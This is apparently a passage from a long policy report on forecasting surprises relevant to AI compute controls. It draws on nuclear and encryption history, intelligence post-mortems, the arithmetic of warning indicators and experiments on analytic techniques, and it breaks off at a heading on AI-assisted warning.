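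Western governments assumed that a country trying to enrich uranium would choose a more modern method, so they looked for signs of centrifuges. Iraq did have a centrifuge project, but it put more effort into electromagnetic separators after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. It could make or buy the large magnets, vacuum chambers and power supplies without raising as much suspicion as an order for centrifuge parts would. The separators needed a lot of space and electricity, so in principle they were visible, but at Tarmiya, the main site, Iraq brought in the power through buried cables. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites before the Gulf War but did not discover the programme.

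The discovery depended on Iraq's defeat. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave international inspectors much greater access, and a defector's information and satellite images helped them decide where to look. On 28 June a team led by David Kay photographed trucks carrying separator parts away from a site near Fallujah, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in early July. It had not yet produced enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

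In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, agreed to control exports of industrial goods that could also be used in a nuclear programme. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger inspection agreement, which gave inspectors more access to undeclared sites in countries that accepted it.

A control based on size failed against centrifuges because they were more efficient. The Iraqi separators escaped notice partly because they were so inefficient that few people expected anyone to use them, but a government in a hurry may not care about cost. Training AI across many sites or on older chips could be a parallel, since it would waste computing power but might avoid the large clusters that regulators watch.

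### Encryption, December 2026

Encryption relies on attackers having limited computing power. Someone without the key has to solve a mathematical problem that would take far too long by any known method. Much of the internet uses problems based on 256-bit elliptic curves, for which the best published attack takes about 2^128 steps, or 3.4 × 10^38. A better method could reduce that number without faster computers, just as better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to train an AI model.

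Cryptographers had long expected quantum computers to provide such a method one day, so they designed "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics. The American standards agency NIST published the first of these in 2024, and governments set deadlines as late as 2035 for switching to them, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026).

AI had also begun to find cryptographic weaknesses by July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already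 changing its cryptographic algorithms.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies found them while testing unreleased models, told the US government, and are keeping their methods secret. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses.

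The public had learned part of this three days earlier, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed.

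Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), an article in The Record. The centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not say whether an attack required a quantum computer, but he said there was no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

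Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The British centre kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

Planners working on the quantum threat accepted that the old mathematics might fail and prepared an alternative. That work also turned out to be useful when AI found these weaknesses, which the planners did not have to predict. ORE had no alternative to its uranium estimates.

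The replacement cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and may decrypt later, and its mathematics could also prove weaker than expected. On 30 November, a group of cryptographers assessed separate results from Anthropic, including a theoretical quantum attack on the type of problem behind NIST's new standards (CIRG, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). At the standards' current size, the attack would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. But it implies that larger versions would gain security much more slowly than experts had believed. The group advised continuing the transition while standardising more varied designs and building systems whose individual schemes can be replaced quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability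 to replace schemes quickly as the real measure of readiness.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, and the Soviet Union found enough of its own once it needed it. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and a country cannot replace their factories by prospecting. Restrictions on chips could therefore last longer than the Western hold on high-grade ore did.

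But uranium limits what its owner can do more firmly than compute does. Better design can reduce the fissile material a bomb needs, but only down to a minimum set by physics. Nobody knows the minimum compute for a dangerous AI capability, and the amount needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. A bomb also uses up its uranium, while the same cluster of chips can train one model after another or serve a customer in a different country.

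AI developments would probably be harder to detect than a nuclear test. The 1949 Soviet test scattered debris that a plane could collect thousands of kilometres away. A training run leaves no such trace, although a large data centre is easy to see and uses a lot of power. If a breakthrough made a small cluster sufficient to train an advanced model, detection would be more like finding a centrifuge plant, and purchases or insiders might provide more evidence than satellites.

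Software advances also leave much less time to respond. At the end of 1951 the Soviet Union still had very few deliverable bombs, according to Burr, and large-scale production began only in 1953, so the United States had several years to adapt after its forecast failed. Each new bomb needed more fissile material, whereas anyone who obtains an AI model's parameters can copy them almost for free and is then limited mainly by the number of chips available to run the copies. Detecting an AI breakthrough soon after it happens may therefore be much less useful than detecting the first Soviet test was.

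The encryption case is closer to AI in this respect, since a new mathematical attack is also information that spreads easily. The companies that discovered the attack happened to be willing to report it and keep the details secret. A developer that found a much cheaper way to train AI would have less reason to tell a government. Defenders can also replace weak encryption with a software update, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it.

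This section includes only cases in which an assumption failed, so they cannot show how often such surprises happen. The same four examples would appear here whether four of eight controls or estimates based on a scarce input had failed, or four of 400. Calculating a rate would require a list of cases chosen without regard to outcome, including the many that nobody writes about because the scarcity lasted. Langan Riekhof and Lin also drew their criteria from known surprises, so adding their examples would not solve the problem.

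A control can still achieve something when the assumption behind it fails. Steury accepts that poor ore handicapped the Soviet programme, even though analysts overestimated the delay. Most of the countries in Kemp's history of centrifuges never built a bomb.

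## Why warnings fail: findings from intelligence post-mortems

CIA analysts learned of calcium shipments from Bitterfeld more than two years before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but still expected the bomb in 1953. Post-mortems, which are studies of what a government knew before a surprise and what it did about it, describe many similar cases. Someone usually had relevant information, and the main explanations differ over whether it got lost, leaders dismissed it, or analysts explained it away.

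### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) examines why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. Wohlstetter separates signals, which point to the coming event, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. Some American intelligence pointed instead to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. The signals were scattered among several agencies. Bureaucracy slowed some of them, and secrecy rules kept others from people who needed them.

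Wohlstetter concluded that the government had enough relevant information but far too much irrelevant information (Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). Signals that now look like clear warnings were ambiguous at the time, and good evidence supported the wrong interpretations. Collecting more information would not necessarily have helped, since it would also have added noise.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, blamed "a poverty of expectations", in which officials concentrate on a few familiar dangers instead of the likely ones. He also describes dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, and people who will not act until they are sure, which is usually too late (passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

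Research on AI training is similarly noisy. Many methods look good in small tests and then fail at large scale, so the first paper on a real breakthrough would resemble many papers on methods that later failed.

### Leaders who hear a warning and dismiss it

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts doubts that reorganising intelligence agencies can prevent warning failures. He argues that evidence is usually ambiguous, that analysts are ambivalent about it, and that reforms adopted after one failure decay over time. Many remedies also create new problems. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on finished analysis. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, officials made the opposite mistake, disregarding warning signs because finished analysis played down the chance of war. A rule that corrected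 one of these errors would have made the other more likely.

Betts mostly blames leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. In a much-studied example, Israel could see the Egyptian and Syrian armies massing near its borders before the 1973 attack that began the Yom Kippur War. Azar Gat's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (INSS, 2024) recounts that Israeli military intelligence attributed the Egyptian build-up to an exercise and the Syrian one to fear of an Israeli attack. Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* (2025) notes that Israeli leaders also hesitated to mobilise because it would hurt the economy and might encourage the other side to prepare for war.

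Dismissing warnings is also usually correct. Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, later compared two parrots, one that predicts war every day and one that predicts peace. After thousands of quiet days, almost everyone would trust the second. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, rejected every prediction of war, and said, "I was only wrong twice." Someone who predicts every month that AI training will not suddenly become much cheaper could have an equally good record, but would likewise miss a sudden drop in cost when it came.

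Leaders also have little time. When Betts worked briefly on the staff of the US National Security Council, he could not read all the relevant analyses, even in a junior post. The CIA's review of Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, supports his view that better analytic procedures cannot prevent failures and that demanding "zero defects" gets in the way of reform. Some failures are inevitable, but procedures could still make them rarer or less harmful.

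### Plausible beliefs that nobody tested

*Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2011) compares two errors by American analysts. In 1978 they believed the Shah of Iran's government was secure, and in 2002 they claimed Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Jervis argues that in both cases they relied more on what seemed plausible than on specific evidence, and did not ask what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

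In Iran, analysts assumed that the Shah would crack down hard if the protests became a serious threat, so while he held back, they could infer that the threat was not serious. Only the Shah's collapse could clearly disprove this belief, and by then a warning was useless. Western agencies also depended on the Shah's own security service for information about public opinion. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, points out that such a service will never admit to foreigners that it is failing at its main task.

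Saddam Hussein had obstructed weapons inspectors despite severe political consequences. James Wirtz, an intelligence scholar, told Defense Media Network that analysts could not imagine a rational leader accepting those consequences with nothing to hide. Western agencies had also failed to detect Iraq's electromagnetic separators before 1991, so a lack of evidence seemed as consistent with a well-hidden programme as with no programme. Jervis thinks that with better analysis the agencies would still have been wrong, but less confident.

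The belief that restricting chips restricts AI capability could go untested in the same way. Whenever a Chinese company releases a strong model, supporters of export controls can attribute it to smuggled chips or distillation. They may be right, but the release tests their belief only if someone measures how much those sources contributed. Opponents of the controls have the same problem when they attribute a Chinese lag to something other than chips.

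### Warnings that defeat themselves

A correct warning can look false afterwards. Suppose analysts predict an attack, the government mobilises, and the enemy calls the attack off because it has lost the advantage of surprise. The warning worked, but the record shows a predicted attack that never happened. Ikani quotes the observation that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms".

In May 1973, Israel's military command thought an attack was more likely than it would in October. None came, and Betts reports that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers. He was right in October but could no longer persuade his colleagues. The lack of an attack in May does not show whether Israel's preparations deterred Egypt or Egypt had never intended to attack then. During the May alert, however, Israel moved a reserve armoured brigade's camp closer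 to the Golan Heights, and Gat credits this move with helping to save the front in October.

Warnings about AI would be only partly self-defeating, because acting on them could prevent the predicted harm but not the technical change behind it. A general can cancel an attack if the enemy has been warned, but researchers will not stop looking for training methods that need less compute because an official predicts that they will find one. If lawmakers lowered a compute threshold in time, they might prevent the harm, and anyone could still measure the new method. An agency could therefore protect its credibility by recording its forecast of the technical change separately from its forecast of the harm. This would not help if the warning led the developer to keep the method secret, because outsiders would then see neither the change nor the harm.

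### Situational and fundamental surprise

After the 1973 war, the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir distinguished between situational and fundamental surprise. In a situational surprise, the victim expected this kind of event, but not at that time or place. A fundamental surprise reveals that the victim's picture of the world was wrong. Lanir illustrated the difference with an old joke in which the lexicographer Noah Webster comes home unexpectedly and finds his wife in the arms of a servant. Her surprise is situational because she only misjudged when he would return, while his is fundamental because he was wrong about his marriage.

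Experts disagree about which surprises count as situational and which as fundamental. Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, classes both the 1973 attack and Hamas's attack of October 2023 as fundamental, because Israeli leaders were wrong about their own ability to deter and defend. Bar calls both situational, since Israel was already watching these enemies closely, and reserves "fundamental" for scenarios that nobody considered possible. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan in 2022, but officials reportedly dismissed it as "imaginary". Under Bar's definition the threat was known because Israel had the plan, whereas under Shapira's the dismissal was evidence that officials misunderstood their situation.

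Shapira's definition is more useful for AI policy than Bar's. Byrnes and others have already described powerful AI that needs very little compute, so its arrival might not be a fundamental surprise by Bar's definition. It would still overturn the assumptions behind governments' compute thresholds and chip controls. A paradigm shift is therefore mostly a fundamental surprise for the officials who rely on those assumptions. A familiar kind of efficiency gain that came two years early would be closer to a situational surprise.

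Lists of warning indicators work much better for situational surprises than for surprises that arise from a wrong picture of the threat. Analysts choose the indicators by imagining how a threat would develop, so if they misunderstand the threat, they list the wrong indicators. Bar compares this to searching only under a streetlight. An agency asks for information about the dangers it knows, and what it receives strengthens its belief that those are the important ones. An office that watched for large data centres and chip purchases could keep reporting no sign of danger while someone trained a dangerous model on ordinary hardware.

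Shapira proposes that intelligence officers study their own commanders' assumptions as well as the enemy, and look for signs that those assumptions no longer fit the enemy. Bar proposes starting with far-fetched hypotheses and working out what early signs each would produce. Both approaches still require someone to think of the right assumption or hypothesis.

Recovery takes longer after a fundamental surprise, because the victim lacks the necessary expertise. Until 1937, American signals intelligence had only one Japanese linguist. After Pearl Harbor it needed many more, but suspicion of Japanese Americans made recruitment harder. A regulator whose staff knew how to audit FLOP counts might be similarly unprepared for an AI design in which FLOP mattered little.

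People may also refuse to learn from the event. Woods, Dekker and colleagues describe in *Error Information* how organisations blame a fundamental surprise on local circumstances and so avoid changing anything. In their example, people had noticed an earlier fire overseas but considered it irrelevant until they had a fire themselves. Officials could likewise attribute the first dangerous low-compute model to one company's unusual talent.

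### Ikani's degrees of warning

Ikani objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, because a process can work well at one stage and break down at another. Ikani instead proposes a typology that scores warnings on three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers how accurately and promptly analysts understood the threat. The process dimension covers whether the warning reached people who could act, and the political dimension covers whether those people took it seriously. Each dimension has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure and complete failure.

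| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 (EU) | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

British planners had long ranked a pandemic among the country's top risks, but they prepared for influenza. In 2018 they scored the impact of pandemic influenza at 5 out of 5 and that of new infectious diseases at only 3. The coronavirus spread more easily than influenza from people without symptoms, and no existing antiviral drugs treated it.

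In the American case, Dutch intelligence penetrated a Russian hacking group in 2014, and the warning reached the FBI by the summer of 2015. An FBI agent then called the Democratic National Committee, which transferred him to a general help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016.

Before Russia annexed Crimea, the EU's consulate there reported suspicious troop movements, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their colleagues directly. Other officials dismissed the two ministers as "Russia hawks". Several governments also had energy ties with Russia to protect.

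A warning can be a full success without preventing the event. Ikani counts the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success because they were accurate and the US government accepted them in time to consider its options. The same warnings failed to convince the French and German governments, partly because the US had been wrong about Iraq. The grade therefore depends on which government's decision is being assessed.

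The typology makes it easier to see which part of a system needs repair, but its grades are judgements without numerical cut-offs. Ikani based them on 23 public records and secondary sources, and another reader might grade the same evidence differently. The three cases illustrate the method but provide little evidence of how often each dimension fails.

### Hindsight and missing successes

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), an early demonstration by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, participants estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical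 Representations Can Guide* (2023), a review of accident models, adds that knowing the outcome makes it harder for investigators to imagine how else events might have gone.

Wohlstetter tried to avoid hindsight bias by reconstructing what each signal looked like in 1941, but even a careful historian knows which signals to look up. A fair test would give analysts all the signals and noise without telling them what happened.

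Most post-mortems also begin with a failure. Investigators who find groupthink or ignored reports before ten disasters still need to know how often these problems occurred before successful warnings and during quiet years. Successes are harder to study, because governments often keep them classified and a prevented attack leaves little to investigate.

Gat's article shows how much the choice of cases matters. It lists 13 attempts to open a war with a surprise attack between 1904 and 1990, all of them successful. Gat argues that the list isn't missing unknown failures, because historians know twentieth-century wars so well. But a list of wars cannot include an attack that an enemy abandoned because the defender was ready. The list therefore shows that surprise is very likely once an attacker goes ahead, but it doesn't show that warning never works. In *Strategic Surprise*, Barnea (2025) replied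 that agencies should improve their preparedness instead of accepting surprise as almost inevitable.

If Gat's list is right, it also weakens psychological explanations for these failures. Gat points out that differences in bias or groupthink cannot explain differences in outcome when every outcome was the same.

### Where a warning about AI would probably fail

According to Shapira, Betts has suggested that the main difficulty is collecting information when a warning concerns technical facts, and analyzing it when the warning concerns political choices. A secret training method is a technical fact, and its developers know that it works. Officials could learn of it from an insider or a mandatory report, but probably not from better analysis of public papers. Gat suspects that American intelligence learned the planned date of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine from an inside source.

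Collecting intelligence matters more for a secret AI breakthrough than the classic cases suggest. Armies had to gather at a border before most of the land attacks on Gat's list, and the defenders could usually see them. A company that needs less computing power does not need a comparable buildup that others could see.

When the method is public, interpretation becomes the harder task, because analysts must pick the important paper out of many and work out whether its gains will hold at larger scale. If nobody has found the new paradigm yet, analysts have no decisive fact to collect and can only judge which assumptions look weak. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI tools to improve planning and short-term forecasts but not to eliminate missing data, misreading or political distortion.

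Officials would be hard to persuade in every case, because they would have to impose costs on developers before any harm had occurred. Researchers who have warned about AI for years could meet the same response as the "Russia hawks", and a company's warning about a competitor would look self-interested. DeepSeek's V3 suggests a simpler failure, in which the right officials never see publicly available figures. California and New York require incident reports only from developers above their thresholds, so an outside researcher who found a dangerous model below those thresholds might have trouble finding the right person to call, as the FBI agent did in 2015.

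## Tests of warning indicators and analytic techniques

Intelligence agencies teach analysts several techniques for interpreting ambiguous evidence, including lists of warning indicators and formal ways to compare explanations. The arithmetic behind warning indicators is well understood, but researchers have tested few of the techniques, and the results for the best-known one are mostly disappointing.

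### The indicator method

A warning indicator is an observable event, chosen in advance, that is more likely to occur if a feared development is under way. Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in strategic warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, described how to use indicators in a classified textbook in the early 1970s, a shortened version of which was made public as *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). Analysts who use the method assume that a country preparing for war must first take certain steps, such as supplying and alerting its troops, which they can list beforehand.

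The calcium shipments of 1947, which pointed to Soviet reactors for making plutonium, illustrate how the method could apply to a technology:

1. State the hypothesis. It should be specific enough to turn out wrong, for example that the Soviet Union is building large reactors to make plutonium.

2. Work backwards to the necessary preparations. Large reactors need a lot of uranium metal, which someone has to extract from ore.

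3. Choose observables. Factories can use very pure calcium to extract the metal, and shipping it by rail leaves a paper trail.

4. Assign collectors. Someone has to watch the chemical plants and railways. Grabo warns that long, general lists are of little use to people in the field, who need to know exactly what to look for and where.

5. Set a level that triggers a report. This could be more calcium than any other industry would need. Grabo notes that a responsible analyst will rarely raise the alarm over a single indication.

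6. Review the list. The best guide is what a country did in a real crisis, and American analysts refined their lists after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Even a major crisis produces only a small fraction of the events on a long list of warning indicators, and intelligence collectors see only some of those. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and whole missile regiments to Cuba, but no sign of this reached the West from inside the Soviet Union. American analysts depended almost entirely on what they saw at sea and in Cuba.

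Indicators are also a poor guide to timing. Analysts once sorted them into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs of war, but largely stopped after finding that the categories could mislead. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting near the border since May, whereas the preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt of 1956 took only a few days. Grabo recommends dating events in a chronology by when they happened, not when the report arrived. For AI, this would mean separating the date a company first used a training method from the date it published the method.

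According to Grabo, analysts who used indicators forecast both North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950 and China's entry into the war. This practitioner's account includes no count of false alarms or comparison with analysts who worked differently, so the case for using indicators rests more on professional experience than on tests.

Indicator-based warning may transfer poorly to technology. Participants in a symposium reported in the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* acknowledged that even people with deep technical expertise may struggle to turn it into specific indicators. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen past surprises, recommends regularly reassessing indicators of sudden hostile acts. For slower changes such as technological revolutions, it instead suggests outside opinions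 and discussions among experts from many fields.

### How much one alarm should change an estimate

Suppose an efficiency breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening in any given year, and an indicator goes off in 80% of the years with a breakthrough and 10% of the years without one. In 1,000 years, 50 would have a breakthrough, and the indicator would go off in 40 of them. It would also go off in 95 of the other 950 years. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct.

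The same calculation is quicker with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures an indicator's diagnosticity, or how strongly it separates one hypothesis from another. Here it is 80% / 10% = 8. The odds before the alarm are 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying them by 8 gives odds of about 0.42 after the alarm, which is again a probability of 30%.

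If the indicator gives no warning, the likelihood ratio is 20% / 90%, and the chance of a breakthrough falls from 5% to about 1.2%. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the chance was already low. Grabo makes a similar point about routine reports that a foreign country's forces are normal. Things are normal about 95% of the time, so such a report would usually be right even if the analyst had no current information.

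Several indicators are much more informative than one, provided they are independent. This means that, once it is known whether a breakthrough has happened, one indicator's result does not help to predict another's. If two independent indicators of the same quality go off, the chance of a breakthrough rises to 77%, and with three it reaches 96%:

(5/95) × 8 × 8 × 8 ≈ 27, or a probability of 96%

But if all three come from one source, they count as a single indicator and the probability stays at 30%. For example, three newspaper reports of a new training method might all rely on the same anonymous employee.

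Partial overlap between indicators weakens the evidence almost as much as complete overlap. Suppose each indicator still has a 10% false-alarm rate, but half of that comes from a shared cause, such as a rumour that sets off all three in 5% of ordinary years. If all three went off, the chance of a breakthrough would then be only about 35%. An agency would learn more from adding one indicator with a separate source than from adding several that depend on the same rumour.

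These examples assume error rates that a real agency would not know. An indicator that gave no alarms in ten years without a breakthrough could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 26% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, one alarm would raise the chance of a breakthrough to only 14%. The detection rate is even harder to estimate because there have been very few breakthroughs to test an indicator against.

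### Lead time and false alarms

Lead time is the interval between a usable warning and the event it warns of. An agency can increase it by reporting on weaker evidence, but this produces more false alarms. The table applies three reporting rules to the three independent indicators above and assumes, for illustration, that the indicators appear 24, 12 and 3 months before a breakthrough.

| Report when | Breakthroughs caught | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is right | Lead time if all three appear |
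|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one goes off | 99% | 26 | 16% | 24 months |
| Any two go off | 90% | 3 | 63% | 12 months |
| All three go off | 51% | 0.1 | 96% | 3 months |

In this example, a legislature that took eighteen months, as New York did, would have to start when the earliest indicator appeared, even though five out of six alarms at that stage are false. If it waited for a second indicator, it would finish about six months too late.

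Whether a 16% chance of a breakthrough justifies a response depends on how the burden of responding compares with the harm it would prevent. If the burden is a tenth of the harm, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10%. A few weeks of extra measurements could easily meet that standard, while a new law might not. Analysts also have their own reasons to wait. The CIA training aid lists fear of crying wolf, being wrong and annoying superiors among the barriers to early warning.

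### Checking assumptions and comparing explanations

Other methods deal with interpretation. The CIA handbook *A Tradecraft Primer* describes "structured analytic techniques", set procedures meant to make analysts' reasoning visible and limit the effect of fixed ideas.

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down their main conclusion and everything that must be true for it to hold, including assumptions that usually go unstated. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, when it might fail and what they would see if it did. The five assumptions behind compute-based rules form such a list, with an observation that would disprove each one. American analysts assumed they knew roughly how much uranium the Soviet Union had. A check in 1947 would have compared that assumption with the calcium shipments that contradicted it.

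The technique requires few resources and addresses the untested beliefs that Jervis found in the Iran and Iraq cases. But analysts use it mainly because it is customary, and those who share a false belief may never think to list that belief.

The analysis of competing hypotheses is a more elaborate technique, meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devoted a chapter to it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts make a table with all the plausible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. They mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and set aside items that do not help distinguish between the explanations. They judge the explanation with the least evidence against it to be the most likely. Finally, they test how much the conclusion depends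 on a few items and list future observations that could change it.

If a small company releases an unexpectedly strong model, it might have found a more efficient training method, distilled a competitor's model or used more chips than it admits. A high benchmark score is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. Evidence that the company never had access to a stronger model would count against distillation.

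The technique's main weakness is that it does not account for base rates, or how common each explanation is before anyone looks at the evidence. An alarm from the indicator described above is unlikely without a breakthrough, so an analyst would mark it as inconsistent with "no breakthrough". On that evidence alone, a breakthrough would rank higher in the table, although the chance of one is only 30%.

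### Experiments on competing hypotheses

The most detailed test, reported in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), randomly assigned 50 practising analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups of 25. One group learned the technique in a half-day training session, while the control group received no training until after the test. Everyone then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The task gave all the probabilities needed to identify the correct answer, which was a tribe with a 46% chance. The next most likely tribe had a 31% chance.

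| Result | Trained group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how diagnostic the facts were | 80% | 32% |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier judgements | 64% | 100% |

A random guess would have been right 25% of the time. The training changed how analysts worked, in some ways for the better, but it did not make them noticeably more accurate (φ = 0.03, where 0 means no association). Trained analysts were much less likely to use base rates (φ = −0.43), and only five of the 25 followed the central instruction to choose an explanation solely by the evidence against it. The last figure for the control group covers only the 16 analysts whose reasoning the researchers could compare with their conclusions.

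With so few analysts, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a range for the technique's effect, from about 24 percentage points worse than the control group to 29 points better. The tribes also differed greatly in size, which put a technique that ignores base rates at a disadvantage. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are less clear than this one, and they see no reason the technique would work better on them.

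The trained analysts also had trouble writing indicators. Eighteen of them proposed 68 future observations that might bear on their conclusion, but 27 of these could have supported or undermined it, depending on the circumstances. Such an indicator is not much use unless someone decides in advance how to interpret each result.

In a 2019 test by Whitesmith that used an intelligence scenario, the technique reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. Many studies of these biases have fewer than 50 participants, though Whitesmith argues that a small study can still detect an effect. Maegherman and colleagues ran a larger test in 2020 with 191 law students, who judged whether a suspect was guilty. The students trained in the technique and the control group both looked mostly for evidence that could clear the suspect, and their final judgements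 did not differ.

One result is partly favourable. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, which Dhami and colleagues review, Lehner and colleagues found that the technique reduced confirmation bias among participants with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced ones. The experienced participants started with less bias, so the technique may help beginners more.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock criticised structured techniques more broadly in 2018, warning that the techniques can make analysts less consistent because each extra step requires another judgement without a clear rule for making it. A technique that corrects for one bias can also push people into the opposite one, for example from overconfidence to excessive doubt. The British experiment supports the point about consistency. Only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule the same way throughout, compared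 with four of the nine in the control group whose scoring could be assessed.

A simple statistical correction worked much better. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) used estimates from the same 50 analysts, many of whom had given the four tribes probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Adjusting the estimates to total 100% and then combining those of several analysts reduced the error by 61%. An agency can do this without retraining anyone, but it needs probability estimates from several people. If they all share the same false assumption, combining their estimates will not remove it.

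### The accuracy of real intelligence forecasts

Experiments with fictional tribes cannot show how well analysts do their normal work. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011 about the Middle East and Africa. In internal drafts, the analysts had given numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

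The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so zero is perfect. Always forecasting the average frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. The analysts were underconfident, as events they rated at 75% happened closer to 90% of the time. Making all the forecasts more extreme by a fixed formula reduced the average gap between forecast and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

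These figures exclude about 16% of the forecasts because their wording was too vague to convert into a number, and about 20% of the rest because the outcome was unclear. Mandel and Barnes repeated the calculation with each group included, and the Brier score rose only to 0.097 and 0.090 respectively. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), extracted 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. It again found good accuracy and underconfidence.

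The Canadian audit's results are encouraging for routine forecasts but provide little evidence about rare surprises. Judging by its published figures, the events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time, far more often than a breakthrough with a 5% yearly chance. The audit also had no control group, so its results cannot show which working methods made the analysts accurate.

Manger and van der Weide looked for a connection between analytic rigour and accuracy in RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025). They scored 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces against seven American standards of good analysis, and checked whether the forecasts had come true. More rigorous reports tended to contain more accurate probabilities, though the correlation was modest (−0.36 between rigour and error). The relationship was clearer among the 80 forecasts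 that put the probability above or below 50%. In a random pairing of a successful forecast with a failed one, the successful one would come from the more rigorous report about three-quarters of the time.

But separating facts from assumptions and considering alternatives, two standards that resemble the techniques above, had no significant relationship with the accuracy of the probabilities. This is only weak evidence against the techniques, because all the trainees had learned structured methods and many of their reports handled alternatives poorly. The overall correlation also does not show that rigour causes accuracy, since better analysts may both write more careful reports and make better forecasts.

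### AI-assisted warning

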